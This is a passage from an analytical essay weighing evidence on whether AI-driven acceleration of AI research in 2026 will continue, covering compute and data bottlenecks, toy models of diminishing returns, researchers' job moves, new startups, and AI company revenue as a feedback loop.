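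Even writers who expect an intelligence explosion take the limit on training compute seriously. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, and concedes that this could "very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index must increase research effort by 15% for the loop to sustain itself. If the return to research were halved, the required increase would be about 31%.

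Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favored large scale but explain it differently. Researchers expected training runs to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that suited large runs and had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, people or AI could look for those methods, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

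This is a good reply to anyone who treats the small-scale figure as a fixed limit, but nobody can test it on the historical record, because training compute has never stopped growing for long. The record is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's results. Their study also ends before developers began large-scale reasoning training.

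For now, the objection applies mostly to self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition has to continue even when training compute is fixed. It is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown in 2027, because companies will probably still be adding chips then.

### Growth spurts that stall

When AI speeds up only part of model training, the resulting growth spurt can look like lasting acceleration at first. In a hypothetical training process, two steps each use 50 units of compute, and people have been making both 1.25 times as efficient every quarter. AI then takes over one step and makes it twice as efficient in the first quarter, four times in the next, then eight times and so on. People keep improving the other step at the old rate. Every training run needs both steps, so the total compute is the sum of what each step uses.

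| Quarter | Cost of the step people improve | Cost of the step AI improves | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 32 | 6.3 | 38.3 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 0.05 | 20.5 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 0.002 | 16.4 | 1.25 |

The last column shows two quarters of acceleration, but the old pace returns by the fifth quarter, even though AI is by then making its own step 32 times as efficient every three months. Someone who saw only that column might expect the acceleration to continue. The lasting benefit to the company is that training costs half of what it would have cost without AI.

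A limit on how efficient a step can get may end a spurt of progress even sooner. Suppose a process has two steps that each cost 50, and AI improves only one of them. If that step is a program that already uses half of its chip's capacity, AI can at most halve its cost, so the total can fall only from 100 to 75 unless people improve the other step.

A spurt of faster progress will last only if AI begins to improve the slow step before the gains from the fast one run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect smaller gains where results are expensive to check, so this may be difficult if the slow step is designing new architectures. A year of faster progress at Anthropic is consistent with either a short spurt or a longer acceleration.

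### The apple-picking model

Agents may run into diminishing returns within a single task as well. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an optimization problem to an apple tree. A robot picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person but cannot reach the high ones. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

share of apples left = λ*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

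where *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the other covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as fast as people do for the same money. With invented dollar amounts, the equation gives these results:

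| Amount spent | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 57% | 78% |
| $500,000 | 45% | 61% |
| $1 million | 40% | 37% |
| $2 million | 40% | 14% |

Agents look much better than people at first, but people overtake them at about $900,000 of spending. The best plan is to spend roughly the first $360,000 on agents and the rest on people. With a budget of $2 million, this leaves only 10% of the possible improvements unfound, so agents are useful even though they cannot replace people. They speed up progress once, and it then continues at the human rate until a better model can find harder improvements.

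Most other models of the feedback loop assume that AI either multiplies what human researchers do or replaces them completely. Under either assumption, a better AI model causes a lasting rise in the pace of research. Cunningham and Shetty get a one-time jump instead because they track which discoveries remain, not just the number that people and AI have already made.

Evidence from early 2026 is consistent with this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend about two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a new optimizer that people invented cut training time by 21%, while two of the AI contributions cut it by about 1% each.

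METR later measured returns to spending on the same contest. Based on contributors' estimates, human labor cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found cheap improvements early but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the point where it levels off is only a rough estimate.

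Skeptics can't simply extrapolate from this plateau, because the robots get taller. Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which the apples are improvements to AI itself, so each harvest increases the next robot's reach. The process sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the current reach. Suppose it takes 16 apples to make the next robot a foot taller. If an extra foot of reach brings in 20 more apples, the next robot gains 1.25 feet, and each gain is larger than the last. If it brings in only 10, the next robot gains about 0.6 feet, and the gains shrink toward zero.

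Nobody has measured this density, and it probably differs from one part of AI research to another. Cunningham and Shetty draw pretraining as a tree with most of its apples near the top, because testing a change at scale is slow and expensive. They draw prompting and other ways of getting more out of a finished model as a tree with many low apples. Their evidence about how high agents can reach is from the spring, and agents have since proved major theorems in mathematics.

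### Data

Part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may come from better data. The term usually covers every improvement that extra compute does not explain. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that this label is misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says most of the measured gains may have come from better data quality.

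Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from methods in small models, but they warn against concluding that methods mattered little. Their measure leaves out much of the work on methods, which went into making larger training runs possible. Filtering out bad text also helps small models more than large ones, because small models have little capacity to waste on it. Most of the datasets Patel and Han compared were selected from the same web crawl, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far.

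Data could limit the feedback loop if new data had to come from people. Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Patel and Han that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different selections of data and keeping the best. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the web was probably a one-time boost, but that companies can more easily expand the data for later training. Much of that data comes from training environments, which are sets of automatically graded tasks that AI can help build.

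Forethought's essay, the most detailed reply, notes that most forecasts of a software explosion rely on getting more capability from the same data, and that researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment. Data quality is a harder problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work or turn existing software into training tasks. Once AI surpasses the best human examples, it will have to create better ones itself. That should be possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but it will take more time and compute.

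Another possible bottleneck is the lack of training data about new ideas. Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and a model that needs many examples to learn might be worse at research on the new design than on the old one. AI could generate the missing examples, but this would take resources.

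Forethought expects these delays to slow an intelligence explosion by less than a factor of two, but not to prevent it. If successive generations of AI would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay at every stage makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so the intervals still shrink. This depends on the delay staying proportionally the same. If the delay factor started at one and doubled with each generation, every interval would be 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant proportional delay but has not measured it.

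The essay expresses less confidence about the earlier stage, in which AI learns to do all of AI research. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgment. If skills learned in one training environment transfer poorly to others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. Data is therefore a more serious obstacle to fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 than to accelerating it once it is automated.

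### Power, money and politics

Compute growth depends on electricity, investment and permission to build. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, companies would need about a thousand times as much in five years as they use now. Even if computing became ten times cheaper in that time, spending on training would have to rise about a hundredfold, and continued growth at that rate would eventually cost more than the economy could support.

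Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth canceled over three years. A cancellation reduces the supply of compute only if the company cannot build elsewhere, and the world's stock of AI chips has kept growing. The cancellations are evidence that politics could come to limit the supply of compute, but weaker evidence that it already does.

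Governments could also act on the models directly. The Trump administration had favored a hands-off approach to AI, but Cunningham and colleagues think its reaction to Claude Mythos makes political barriers more likely. Even a short delay in releasing models would reduce the income that pays for more chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a limit on chips would slow AI both directly and by slowing progress in algorithms. Such limits could prevent an acceleration even if AI were capable of one.

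### METR's search for a bottleneck

METR looked for signs of these limits at Anthropic. According to Lorica, it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that it saw no strong diminishing returns. This is the best evidence against an imminent stall, because METR saw internal data and the theoretical models were built without it.

However, the finding covers one year at one company whose supply of chips is still growing, so it can't show whether progress would keep accelerating with fixed compute. Whitfill and Wu ask that question, as do Gundlach and colleagues.

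Outsiders also have little way to check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report, including details about bottlenecks. These details matter because a stall can be hard to predict from the overall pace. In the two-step example, progress is fastest in the second quarter, just before it begins to slow. By then the step that AI improves accounts for only 16% of the cost, so predicting the slowdown requires knowing the cost of each step, not just the total.

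## Researchers' moves, resignations and new companies

Anthropic withheld the details that would show whether its research is nearing a bottleneck, but many of its staff can see them. Outsiders without such data often watch what insiders do. In 2026 several of the best-known researchers in AI changed jobs, and three of them began working on using AI to speed up AI research. Confirming these moves is much easier than saying what they are evidence of.

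### The main moves of 2026

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced on May 19 that he was joining Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he joined the pretraining team to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He said the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" and that he was excited to get back to research.

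A month later, Google lost two leading researchers in two days. On June 18, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer and co-led Google's Gemini models, announced that he was moving to OpenAI (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). On June 19, John Jumper said he would leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He had shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).

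In late July, Lilian Weng stepped down from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she had co-founded, saying that stress and illness had pushed her too far. Within two days, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining the company to work on recursive self-improvement, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*.

On August 5, Google announced that Demis Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chair, as well as chief scientist of the parent company, Alphabet. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis also told staff that Jeff Dean was leaving after 27 years to start an independent company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest.

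| Date in 2026 | Person | Change | Company whose internal work the person knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Andrej Karpathy | From education to Anthropic | OpenAI, until 2024 |
| June 18 | Noam Shazeer | From Google to OpenAI | Google |
| June 19 | John Jumper | From Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Google |
| July 29 | Lilian Weng | From Thinking Machines to OpenAI | Thinking Machines, and earlier OpenAI |
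| August 5 | Demis Hassabis | From chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind | Google |
| August 5 | Jeff Dean | From Google to his own startup, Discovery Loop | Google |
| September | Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic | Anthropic |

Even basic reports of who has moved need checking. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) lists Dean among the researchers who went to Anthropic, but Google's announcement and Dean's own both contradict this. In July, Karpathy shortened his online profile, removing Anthropic along with Tesla, OpenAI and Stanford, and people on social media concluded that he had quit Anthropic. 杨 (2026) reports his denial in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*.

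### What the movers could have known

Many observers reason that frontier researchers see models long before the public does, so their career choices reveal what they have seen. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* calls the upheaval at Google "the clearest institutional evidence yet" that the people building AI see something extraordinary coming.

*Anthropic CEO急了：新人都是冲钱来的* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, cites a search by Claude that found eight chief technology officers of billion-dollar startups who had joined Anthropic, seven of them as ordinary technical staff. It concludes that they must have seen a capability curve still hidden from everyone else. It also says that the public learns the truth 12 to 24 months after such a signal, but gives no examples of this delay.

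The argument works only if these people saw the curve before they accepted the job. But a technology chief at another company has no access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic has little reason to show them to someone who may turn down the job and join a competitor. Candidates can pick up hints from friends and interviewers, but those are much weaker evidence than the data itself.

Shazeer and Jumper knew Google's unreleased work, so their departures are better evidence about Google than about the companies they joined. Researchers also compare employers, so someone who thinks OpenAI is ahead of Google has a reason to move whether recursive self-improvement is one year away or twenty.

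Karpathy's case is different because he came from outside the leading companies, and his return suggests that he thought frontier research had become more important. But much of what had impressed him was public. Fortune (2026) describes his new job as building on his March experiment, in which an agent cut the training time of a language model by 11%. His opinion of that result deserves weight because few people know more about training models, but it doesn't reveal anything secret.

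Hassabis had inside knowledge, and he wrote to staff that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, felt "close at hand". His words are more informative than his change of role, but he had said similar things in public before, and AGI is not the same as recursive self-improvement. He also plans to spend more time on drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company. Someone who expected AI to start improving itself might change roles to have time to think about the consequences, as Hassabis says he wants to do, but someone tired of running a large organization might make the same change.

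### Pay, chips and management

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines to return to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". This is one person's account, though that person was in touch with people at Thinking Machines.

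Shares make a company more attractive to recruits when it is about to go public. OpenAI was preparing to do so when Shazeer joined, and Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic had begun asking candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. According to 新智元, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that more newcomers are coming for the money than for the mission. He has a better view of recruits' motives than outsiders do, and his warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that they come because they have seen where AI is heading.

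Researchers also move to get access to chips. Fortune suggests that this contributed to the January departures, because new laboratories lack the large computing clusters of established ones, though even the established ones complain of shortages. If researchers change jobs to get more compute, they evidently believe that a lack of compute for experiments limits what they can achieve, which supports the case that compute is a bottleneck for RSI.

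Access to data may matter just as much to people who study AI's effects. The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies the feedback-loop calculation, joined Anthropic's research institute in June while on leave from Stanford. Anton Korinek, who helped extend the theory of such loops in April, has also joined the company. An economist who wanted to measure how much research effort a better model adds would join a company that has the data, whatever he expected to find.

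Management trouble explains much of the turnover at Google. Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that several employees had resigned over an April agreement letting the Pentagon use Google's technology. Google didn't link the leadership changes to the delay, and a spokesperson said Hassabis's new role and Dean's departure were unconnected.

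One outsider quoted there, the entrepreneur Dan Shipper, thinks that Google has to catch up in coding but that Hassabis cares more about other research, such as models of how the physical world behaves. If Shipper is right, Hassabis stepped back partly because he doubted that coding agents were the best route to his goals. His move would then be a poor sign for anyone who expects coding agents to start recursive self-improvement.

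Shazeer had also left Google once before over similar complaints, so he probably didn't need secret knowledge about RSI to decide to leave again. 虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) recounts that he first quit in 2021, frustrated that Google would not approve the release of a chatbot he had worked on. Google got him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion licensing deal, but new conversational products still had to pass reviews by several departments, which could take months.

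Finally, researchers may copy one another. 新智元 quotes a popular commentator who asked why so many people would join Anthropic unless it had some astonishing secret. Recruits can reason the same way. If three people join for good reasons and ten more join because those three did, the thirteen moves reflect only three independent judgments.

### Talent flows and their denominators

Counting researchers' moves can correct for the attention that famous people get, but only if the count is compared with the right total. The Business Index reports that a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind go to Anthropic, and in the same item that half of DeepMind's talent is "quietly walking across the street". The second claim does not follow from the first. If a laboratory had 1,000 researchers and 80 left in a year, a quarter of the leavers would be 20 people, or 2% of the staff.

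The fact that a quarter of DeepMind's leavers joined Anthropic may not even show that they preferred it. If Anthropic had a quarter of the research vacancies they might want, a quarter of them would end up there by choosing at random. To show a preference, the data would have to include Anthropic's share of the vacancies and the number of people moving from Anthropic to DeepMind.

The evidence from the eight technology chiefs has the same problem. More than a thousand private companies are worth over a billion dollars, so eight is less than 1% of the technology chiefs at such companies. The search also started from people who had joined Anthropic, and nobody reports a matching search for those who went to OpenAI, Google or a new startup.

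Researchers were moving to Anthropic well before the signs of acceleration appeared. In June 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) already described the contest as one-sided. METR's trial that spring had found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and METR dates the change in Anthropic's pace to late 2025, so the early movers can't have been reacting to it. They may have foreseen it, but people who join a promising company often expect it to make progress.

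Meta's recruitment in 2025 is the best test of the argument that researchers' moves reflect what they know about unreleased work. More than a dozen former OpenAI employees joined Meta's AI unit within two months, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had been a key researcher on OpenAI's first reasoning model and became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory. These people knew OpenAI's unreleased work, and they left a leading company for one that was trying to catch up.

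Meta's offers, which reached $100 million, explain the wave of researchers leaving OpenAI for Meta much better than the logic now applied to Anthropic does. That logic would imply that they had seen something remarkable at Meta, or had seen that nothing remarkable was coming at OpenAI. But a year later, OpenAI's models had kept improving, and Axios named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Meta, as the companies putting pressure on Google.

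The pool of candidates is also small. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies more as one connected system that hires from the same few researchers than as isolated rivals. Most moves therefore rearrange existing talent, which may help one company overtake another without speeding up the field as a whole.

### Startups that aim to automate AI research

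Founding a company looks like a stronger commitment than changing employers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean and Ghemawat's company, Discovery Loop, also includes Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, two other senior Google researchers. Dean says its mission is to automate machine learning, science and engineering, starting with large-scale machine learning experiments. The company plans to be its own first customer, so that each improvement to its system helps build the next.

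The plan is designed to create a feedback loop, and the founders have seen more of Google's research than almost anyone. But current systems are already better at running experiments than at any other part of AI research, so the plan would make sense even if AI remained poor at choosing research questions. Dean also gave an ordinary reason for leaving. He told the *New York Times* that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest.

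One could even argue that his departure suggests a slower timetable, because someone who expected an existing laboratory to automate AI research within months would have little reason to start again from nothing. At launch, the company had no office and still had to build its infrastructure and models. Google is an investor and will supply computing power, which reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

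The investors have less direct knowledge than the founders.

| Company | Founders named in reports | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher, Jeff Clune and others | More than $650 million |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | First round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, not yet closed at launch |

Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins and Doerr Capital are also backing Discovery Loop. Dean says the founders pitched to only a handful of firms, so investors were keen. But four people with such records could probably have raised money for almost any plan, so it is hard to tell how much of the investors' confidence is in RSI and how much is in the team.

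Clune's own forecast, about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years, is the clearest reason not to infer a probability from the founding of a company. He could hold that view and still have good reason to found one. If a founder's stake would be worth $5 billion after a success and nothing otherwise, a 10% chance of success makes it worth $500 million on average. People can sensibly devote their careers to something they expect to fail, or to take much longer than two years.

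### More informative choices

A career choice is better evidence when the person had inside knowledge and gave something up. In July 2025, Amodei said on the *Big Technology Podcast* that he had spoken to many Anthropic employees who turned down Meta's offers, some of whom wouldn't talk to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Fortune (2025) put Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion. These employees knew the company's plans and had a lot to lose by staying.

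With hindsight, many may have lost nothing by staying. By July 2026 Anthropic's valuation was nearly $1 trillion, about 16 times its earlier level. Ignoring dilution, someone with $6.5 million of shares would have gained almost $100 million. Staff who foresaw this rise may have done so because they knew customers would pay for Claude. They may also have stayed out of loyalty, or because they disliked Meta.

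Coxon's resignation belongs in this more informative group because he had worked at Anthropic. People who leave shortly before a public offering often forgo shares they have not yet earned, so greed is an unlikely motive. Still, whether a resignation in protest is evidence about RSI depends on the reason for it. The employees who left Google over the Pentagon agreement also made a sacrifice, but their reason had nothing to do with how fast AI was improving. A resignation over a company's conduct is good evidence about that conduct, but it is evidence that a feedback loop is near only if it comes with a claim about the technology that others can check.

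How a company assigns its own staff is even more useful evidence, because its managers have seen both the current models and the next ones. Anthropic's new team and OpenAI's RSI work each take researchers and chips away from other projects, which managers would be unlikely to accept if they thought AI contributed nothing to research. This supports the claim that AI already speeds up research, though METR's measurements support it more directly.

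These moves give less support to the claim that AI could soon work alone. Anthropic asked Karpathy's group to use Claude to accelerate research, and people could keep directing that research indefinitely. Weng's writing on RSI is largely about improving the software around a model, so a team under her might make great progress without automating the design of successor models. The term RSI is also fashionable. When OpenAI published two pieces about RSI on the same day in September, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) joked that it was "RSI day" there and suggested that the term was the company's new AGI. Companies can easily relabel existing projects, so the number of people and chips assigned to a team matters more than its name.

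### Why companies still hire

Hiring is a signal in the skeptics' favor, because companies would have little reason to compete for researchers if AI were about to take over AI research. Staff numbers at the leading companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and 新智元 puts a senior software engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $562,000 a year. Even Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research, made hiring people one of its first tasks.

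This is good evidence that AI can't yet do the whole job. It is weaker evidence about how soon it will, because automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. Suppose research needs equal parts of judgment and execution, combined as in Kwa's simplest model, and AI multiplies execution by nine. Output triples, and so does the value of a little extra judgment. The exact figure depends on how easily execution can replace judgment, but in the cases Kwa considered it lies between about two and three:

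| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output | Rise in the value of extra judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4-fold | 2-fold |

A company in this position should pay more for people who choose good experiments, even as it needs fewer people to write code. Anthropic's reported difficulty in reviewing all its AI-written code fits this account. The technology chiefs who took non-management jobs fit it too, since an expert may get more done with many agents than with many subordinates.

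Human judgment would lose value only once AI could supply equally good judgment for less money. Until then, demand for good researchers could keep rising, and hiring might look much the same one year before full automation as ten years before. Strong hiring is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI already does the research alone, but only weak evidence against a forecast that it will do so in 2028.

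Some appointments have more to do with compute than judgment. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Microsoft's president of AI platform and a former head of data center construction at Meta. Anthropic evidently expects to need much more hardware. That is compatible with rapid progress, but acceleration would be self-sustaining only if it continued without added hardware or staff, and growth in either makes this harder to test.

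A change in the kind of people companies recruit would be more revealing than a change in the number. If AI were taking over execution, vacancies for junior engineers should shrink before those for senior researchers. If it were also taking over judgment, a company could stop replacing senior researchers who left and its models would keep improving at the same pace.

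## Revenue, investment and share sales

AI companies need money for researchers and hardware, and in 2026 customers began to supply much more of it. Revenue measures how useful customers find today's models, so it is a poor measure of whether AI is improving faster, though some observers take its growth as a sign of this. It could be an important cause of faster improvement, because it pays for the chips and data that make later models better.

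### The latest figures

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the three months to September 30, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was $10 billion, about 2.6 times as much as a year earlier (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*). Both companies grew by nearly half in one quarter, which was a slowdown for Anthropic but a speedup for OpenAI, which had grown by only 18% in the second quarter (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*).

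| Company | Revenue, second quarter | Revenue, third quarter | Growth, second quarter | Growth, third quarter | Third-quarter growth, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 144% | 47% | 4.7-fold |
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | 18% | 49% | 5.0-fold |
| Both | $18.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 75% | 48% | 4.8-fold |

The totals are approximate because the companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic look larger by comparison but affects growth rates much less.

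### Combined growth can rise when no company speeds up

Earlier in 2026, Todd examined whether revenue was accelerating. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. However, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

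Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year:

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7-fold |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9-fold |
| 4 | 7,290 | 100,000 | 107,290 | 8.6-fold |

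Total revenue growth is the average of the two companies' growth, weighted by their shares of the previous year's revenue. It rises toward tenfold but cannot exceed it. The last column looks much like Todd's series, even though each company in the example grows at a constant rate.

Todd recognized this and said the important question was how fast Anthropic would grow once it had most of the revenue. If it kept growing tenfold, the industry as a whole would be accelerating, but if it had mainly been taking market share, its growth would slow to OpenAI's rate. The third quarter gives an early answer, as combined growth fell from an annualized rate of more than ninefold in the second quarter to 4.8-fold, almost the same as in 2025.

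One quarter's results could be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown partly on a period when Anthropic's models were less competitive, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. But so far, revenue doesn't show the acceleration that seemed to be under way in the spring.

### What revenue measures

Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a test, but can't easily get thousands of businesses to keep paying for something useless. He thinks prices are more likely to understate a model's value than to overstate it, because free models compete with paid ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a time. By that measure, the value to users was well above what the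 companies earned.

Because of this gap, revenue can change a lot even when the models stay the same. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had used the models just as much at the old prices, its revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

Revenue also depends on adoption. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Some were paying for better models, and others had only just worked out how to use the ones they had. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges, so an agent that needs twice as much text to finish a task can bring in up to twice the revenue with no added benefit to the customer.

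Revenue also lags behind research. Anthropic's growth fell by two-thirds in the same quarter that METR investigated the company and found its models were improving at about twice the earlier pace. Both can be true because METR's data included unreleased models, which earn nothing. Customers also choose by comparing released models, so a company that is improving faster than before can still lose business to a competitor whose models are slightly better.

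### How revenue could strengthen the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues add an economic feedback loop to the algorithmic one. Better models raise output, which pays for more compute and data. Output can mean the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. They consider it self-evident that the economic loop already operates within companies.

Acceleration then depends on the sum of several loops. With their assumption that compute and data purchases rise in proportion to revenue, and using the single measure of research effort from their calibration, the condition is

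core loop + *v* × (*t* + *d*) + *v* × *a* × *r* × *s* > 1

Here *v* is the proportional rise in revenue from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The constants *t*, *d* and *a* measure how strongly capability responds to training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. The return to research is *r*, and *s* is compute's share of research spending. The middle term represents larger training runs and better data. The last term represents chips that speed up the search for better algorithms.

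In the training loop, doubling training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points. If that gain at least doubles revenue, the company can afford the next doubling of compute as quickly as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the full estimate to future work, but public figures allow a rough illustration. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose about 5.1-fold, while the best ECI score rose by about 16 points. Revenue therefore grew 1.6-fold for each 4.5-point gain, short of a doubling. The table adds the other loops. Its value for the core loop comes from METR's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic. The calculation is based on the assumption that compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, and it leaves out data.

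| Loop | Strength if better models caused all the revenue growth | Strength if they caused half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop, with compute fixed | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Revenue pays for training compute | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Revenue pays for research compute | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Total | 1.34 | 0.79 |

"Half" here means that better models account for a 2.3-fold rise in revenue and wider adoption for the other 2.3-fold. The total is above one in one case and below one in the other, so the result depends on how much more customers would have spent if the models had stopped improving, which nobody has established.

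Even a total above one would not mean a sudden takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, since companies have to collect the money, order chips and build data centers. Higher compute prices would also weaken the loop. If revenue doubles while the price of compute rises by 30%, a company can buy only about 1.5 times as much compute.

### Customers' money and investors' money

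The illustration treats revenue as the source of funds. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies have mostly relied on outside investors, who invest based on what they expect models to earn later. Building a data center and training a model take a long time, so a company that waited for revenue before ordering chips would fall behind competitors that borrowed or sold shares.

OpenAI still fits this description. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so revenue covered a little less than half of its costs. Anthropic fits it much less well. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, only half a billion more than its revenue. Its compute costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but about $72 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments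 as the company became more valuable, rather than from spending.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, estimate that the money from its November share sale will cover one year of compute costs. The company can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep putting in money.

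For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that output in the model could stand for an AI company's whole budget, however it raises the money. The relevant number would then be how much more a company can spend after its models improve. Investors might invest a huge sum after a small improvement, or nothing after a large one they had already expected. A financial panic could also weaken the loop, even if the technology were still improving.

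### The wider economy

AI revenue is still small compared with the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, roughly a thousandth of world output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Because productivity would rise more than output, firms would need slightly fewer workers.

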